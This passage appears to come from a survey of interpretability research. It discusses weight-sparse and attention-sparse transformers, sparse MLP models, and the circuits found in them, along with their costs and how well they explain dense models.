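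Training a model to use few attention connections does not simplify its normalisation. The gated models keep all their normalisation layers, and the attribution graphs freeze the normalisation scales along with the attention patterns. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* simplifies both attention and normalisation, but only in a small model.

### Transformers with sparse weights

Making the weights sparse, rather than the attention pattern, directly reduces how many parts of the model interact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as the first half of training progressed, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each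 neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream. They also limited activations, so that about one in four was nonzero at the points where layers read and write.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. Each node in a circuit is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one entry of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes it. Nodes outside the circuit are fixed at their average activation over the training text. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes.

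Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient for their tasks.

This test is stricter than an attribution graph in one respect, because the pruned model computes its own attention patterns and normalisation scales, so the circuit has to produce attention that works. However, the removed nodes are still replaced with constant averages that the circuit does not compute, and Gao and colleagues accept that this replacement is an imperfect test of a circuit's faithfulness.

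### Attention inside the sparse circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 weights. Two neurons in the first MLP detect quotation marks: one responds to any opening mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron for its key and the second for its value. Its query is a positive constant at the last token, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Within the circuit, the constant query and the quotation-mark key fully explain the attention score.

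A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to everything and computes the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head uses this average in its query. If the average is high enough, the later head's score exceeds a fixed threshold (a learned number in the softmax denominator), and the head writes a signal for "nested list".

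The first of these heads shows that many attention edges can have a short explanation. Draye and colleagues' penalty would apply to every edge of this head and push the model towards another solution, which might be harder to describe.

The second head acts somewhat like a neuron, as in Huben and Morris's construction, but in a trained model. If the attention pattern were frozen, the graph would have no edge from the bracket count to the answer through this head.

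The explanation also led to correct predictions about the full model's errors on new inputs. Because the circuit averages over the text, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long list should dilute the average until the model treats a nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and worked through each by hand in about a day. The third tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and another uses the name to find that place later. Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the model. In the bracket circuit, 283 weights connect the 6 main channels to the rest of the model, and the simple description leaves out dozens of further nodes.

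This work focuses less on normalisation. The models use RMSNorm to keep zeros in the residual stream at zero and to let researchers fold the gain into the weights without adding nonzero weights. The models still divide activations by their root mean square, and no node in the circuits represents this division.

Gao and colleagues criticise QK attribution on ordinary models because the head loadings are dense, meaning that many heads contribute to one graph edge. They attribute this to superposition across heads and say the result is usually not a simple attention circuit. Results from GPT-2 support the claim that many heads are involved, since the dense model needed more than forty for one antonym. But in Kamath and colleagues' published examples, fairly small sets of heads carried the relevant graph edges. Superposition across heads is also still a hypothesis, so the cause is less certain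 than the criticism implies.

### The price of sparse weights

When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but usually made the circuits larger.

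The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because hardware processes scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will probably never match the capabilities of leading models. Sparse attention takes far less computation because it starts from a model that is already trained, but it leaves the model's weights and MLPs dense.

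### Sparse MLPs and simpler substitutes for attention

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made MLP activations sparse instead of attention connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP and keeps only the 8 most active for each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

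The circuits are small as well. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" at least 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 further prompts, fewer than about 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12. But the attention layers are ordinary and keep running while the researchers switch neurons off, so a list of 11 neurons doesn't explain how the information that Jack is hungry reached the last word.

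The model is useful for checking dictionaries because its correct features are known. A transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the real neurons' output directions, compared with 0.47 for an SAE's. Even the transcoder recovered the directions only roughly, although the model was built to suit it. This work includes no similar test for attention dictionaries such as Lorsa. Such a test would require a model whose attention units are known in advance.

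There is some evidence that sparse attention layers in vision models compute something simpler. In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) replaced attention layers in image classifiers with Mamba or LSTM modules, which process a sequence step by step, and trained these to imitate the original layers. The last layers, where attention is sparsest, were the easiest to replace. In the largest model, replacing the last three of twelve layers with LSTMs lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 76.2%, while replacing the first three lowered it to 73.4%. Replacing the last three with Mamba modules did not lower accuracy. The order of difficulty among the other layers was less regular, and late layers may be easier to replace for reasons other than sparsity.

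Ren and colleagues also controlled sparsity directly, by making the original model drop more of its image tokens. The more it dropped, the closer the substitutes came to its accuracy. But the original also became less accurate and therefore easier to match, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that sparse attention is easier to imitate. The purpose of the work is speed, and a Mamba module is no easier to explain than an attention layer. Still, if sparse attention is easier to imitate, a Lorsa layer trained on a sparse model might leave smaller errors.

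### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

Sparse training may change how a model works. Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after sparse training. The lists of the most important heads overlapped by about 40–50% on IOI and on a task that involves choosing a later year. Each sparse head's open edges overlapped by 5–10% with the same number of strongest edges in the original head, compared with 2–5% for heads paired at random.

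In their survey, Barez and colleagues, including Draye, interpret the success of sparse training as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The overlap figures suggest instead that training moved much of the computation to new edges. If it had only removed noise, most of the surviving edges should have been strong already.

Draye and colleagues reply that they never meant to preserve the original circuits. They argue that dense models often spread a behaviour over too many components to interpret, and that sparse training is meant to reorganise it. This is a good answer for anyone who intends to replace the original model with the sparse one, which is realistic because the sparse model's loss is low. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the original GPT-2 behaves as it does. The GPT-2 models without normalisation have the same limitation.

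Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" before each attention layer and MLP to translate each model's activations into the other's. During training, they also ran hybrids that start as one model and switch to the other partway through, and rewarded hybrids whose predictions matched the dense model's.

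Gao and colleagues then changed one entry in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. When the entry represented the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, and Gao and colleagues describe them as preliminary. They show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways a bridge can translate, but not that the dense model computes or moves that information through the same attention heads.

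Making a nested list very long also caused dense models of similar ability to get its depth wrong, which hints that they also average over the text. But other ways of counting brackets might also fail on long lists.

All the circuits in this work come from short, narrow tasks. Draye and colleagues reply that this is normal in interpretability research and that some of their tasks are harder than usual. Their results are therefore comparable with earlier ones, but they leave open whether sparse attention would make it simpler to explain how a model processes, say, a long argument, where it may have to combine information from hundreds of places. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if their method scales well, and think researchers might need automated tools to understand them. They also allow that more capable models may do some things in ways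 that have no simple description.
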